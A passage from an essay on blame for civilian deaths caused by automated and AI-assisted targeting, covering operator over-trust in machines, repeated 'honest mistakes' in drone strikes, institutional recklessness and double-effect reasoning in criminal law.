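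Coco's account of excessive trust in machines helps explain why. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide whether to override the system, but they trusted it and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. In experiments, pilots relied too much on automated systems, such as those that detect engine fires, even after learning that the systems could be wrong. People are more likely to trust a machine too much when it has a good record, when they have little to do themselves, or when they are monitoring several machines at once.

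An operator who fully trusts the machine does not think the target might be a civilian, so she neither accepts that possibility nor knowingly takes a risk. Coco concludes that a mistaken belief that the target is lawful can rule out intent, knowledge and recklessness, though perhaps not negligence. At the International Criminal Court, the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. Better software could therefore reduce the number of civilians killed while making it harder to convict anyone for the deaths that still occur.

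Teaching operators to distrust the machine can cause other mistakes. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, and Coco mentions reports that this happened partly because the crew did not trust the ship's computer when it was right.

Bo's conclusion is more persuasive about the person at the screen than about people who have seen the test results and have time to consider them. B., the Israeli officer who used Lavender, could hardly say he had never thought of the risk of a mistake. A general who sets the threshold, or decides that one officer will approve thirty targets a day, does not have to decide in a minute, unlike the Patriot's operators. He may also know that his decision will make the officer at the screen less careful.

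### When repeated mistakes stop being innocent

The Pentagon called the Kabul strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that few if any civilian deaths in the American drone programme deserve that description. They hold that we can blame someone for a harm she did not expect if her failure to expect it shows too little concern for the victims. On this view, we can blame a driver who kills a cyclist while reading his messages, even though he did not want or expect the death.

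They draw on the political scientist Neta Crawford's idea of systemic collateral damage, meaning accidents that predictably recur because of how a military organisation works. Crawford observed that civilian killings rose and fell when American forces changed their rules of engagement. This counts against treating those deaths as unavoidable, since commanders could influence their number.

Repetition alone does not prove indifference, however, because an army that carries out ten thousand strikes will make many mistakes even if it takes great care. Twelve unrelated mistakes might be consistent with such care, but not twelve strikes on lorries carrying pipes, if the army knew about the first few and could have corrected the fault. The first such strike may be an honest mistake, but by the second or third, somebody should have asked what the lorries had in common. Martić's second day of rocket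 fire is an extreme case, because one day was enough to learn what the weapon did.

But an army can avoid reaching that point by not investigating its strikes. Talbert and Wolfendale cite evidence that the American military improperly investigated many civilian killings and often covered them up. If only confirmed mistakes counted, an army could appear more innocent by investigating less. We should therefore also count the mistakes that a reasonable investigation would have found.

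Talbert and Wolfendale judge how much care is enough by asking how much the United States would demand from a foreign military whose operations endangered American civilians. This is a useful test of excuses, though it does not produce an exact number or require that no civilian ever die. For example, few people in Washington would call it an honest mistake if a foreign army killed a third American lorry driver because of a fault it knew about.

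### Whether an institution can be reckless

Suppose an engineer reports that the software confuses pipes with rocket tubes. The procurement office keeps the report but sends commanders a one-page summary that gives only the overall accuracy. An intelligence analyst knows that farmers are laying irrigation pipes this month but has never heard of the fault. The commander asks whether the munition is reliable, gets an honest yes, and launches it. Each of them may have behaved reasonably, yet together they knew almost everything needed to predict the driver's death.

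Talbert and Wolfendale think that an institution can be to blame when a commander's belief is honest and reasonable given what she was told, but she would not have held it if she had known what others in the institution knew. Institutions often need to divide information among many people, but doing so becomes culpable when they also hide or ignore what they could find out about the people they kill.

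Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's similar account of air strikes. The person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander pushed for a low figure, while the commander relies on that figure in good faith, so each can blame someone else. Bo expects AI to make this worse by adding people and decisions, from labelling the training data to supervising the weapon. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such a system.

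The army in the example does not seem to have been reckless about the first lorry, because recklessness requires knowing about the risk and nobody in the army knew. It was negligent, because it had no reliable way of getting the engineer's warning to the commander. But suppose that after three similar deaths, army headquarters has reports linking them to the fault and keeps the same software and one-page summary. The information has now reached the part of the army that makes the policy, so it is reasonable to call the policy reckless.

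Often a particular officer at headquarters will be the reckless one, and blaming "the army" can protect him. But the officer who read the first report may have left the post before the third arrived, and a committee may have kept the software without any member seeing all three reports. The policy would still show how little the drivers' lives counted in the army's decisions. An institution is harder to punish than a person, but punishing it can compensate the families and change how it passes on warnings.

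### Whether recklessness adds anything

A defender of double effect could say that none of this requires a new category. A reckless person takes an unjustified risk, and to judge whether a risk is unjustified we have to compare it with the expected benefit and ask whether she could have reduced it. The proportionality condition already requires that comparison, and the duty to limit harm already requires her to take precautions. The commander who ignored the free update failed in that duty, so we can condemn her launch without knowing whether she was callous, lazy or overconfident.

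This is largely right about whether the launch was permissible. Suppose an indifferent commander installs the update, closes the road and shortens the search only because her orders require it. The drivers are as safe as they would be under a commander who cared about them. She lacks Walzer's second intention, but it is hard to see why that should make her launch wrong. The drivers' protection comes from the effort to reduce the harm, and the intention matters mainly because people who lack it usually make less effort when nobody is checking.

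But the argument works only if double effect includes a duty to investigate, because a commander who closes every warning without reading it foresees very little. If it does, her launch can be impermissible under double effect even if recklessness is not a third relation to harm alongside intending and foreseeing.

Criminal law still needs the category, because breaking a duty of care is not always a crime and people who break one are not all equally to blame. Coco describes Jens David Ohlin's proposal for a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, and suggests that offences with a lower mental requirement could carry shorter sentences. A court could then convict the commander who read about the pipes and launched anyway, even if it did not find that she was trying to kill the driver.
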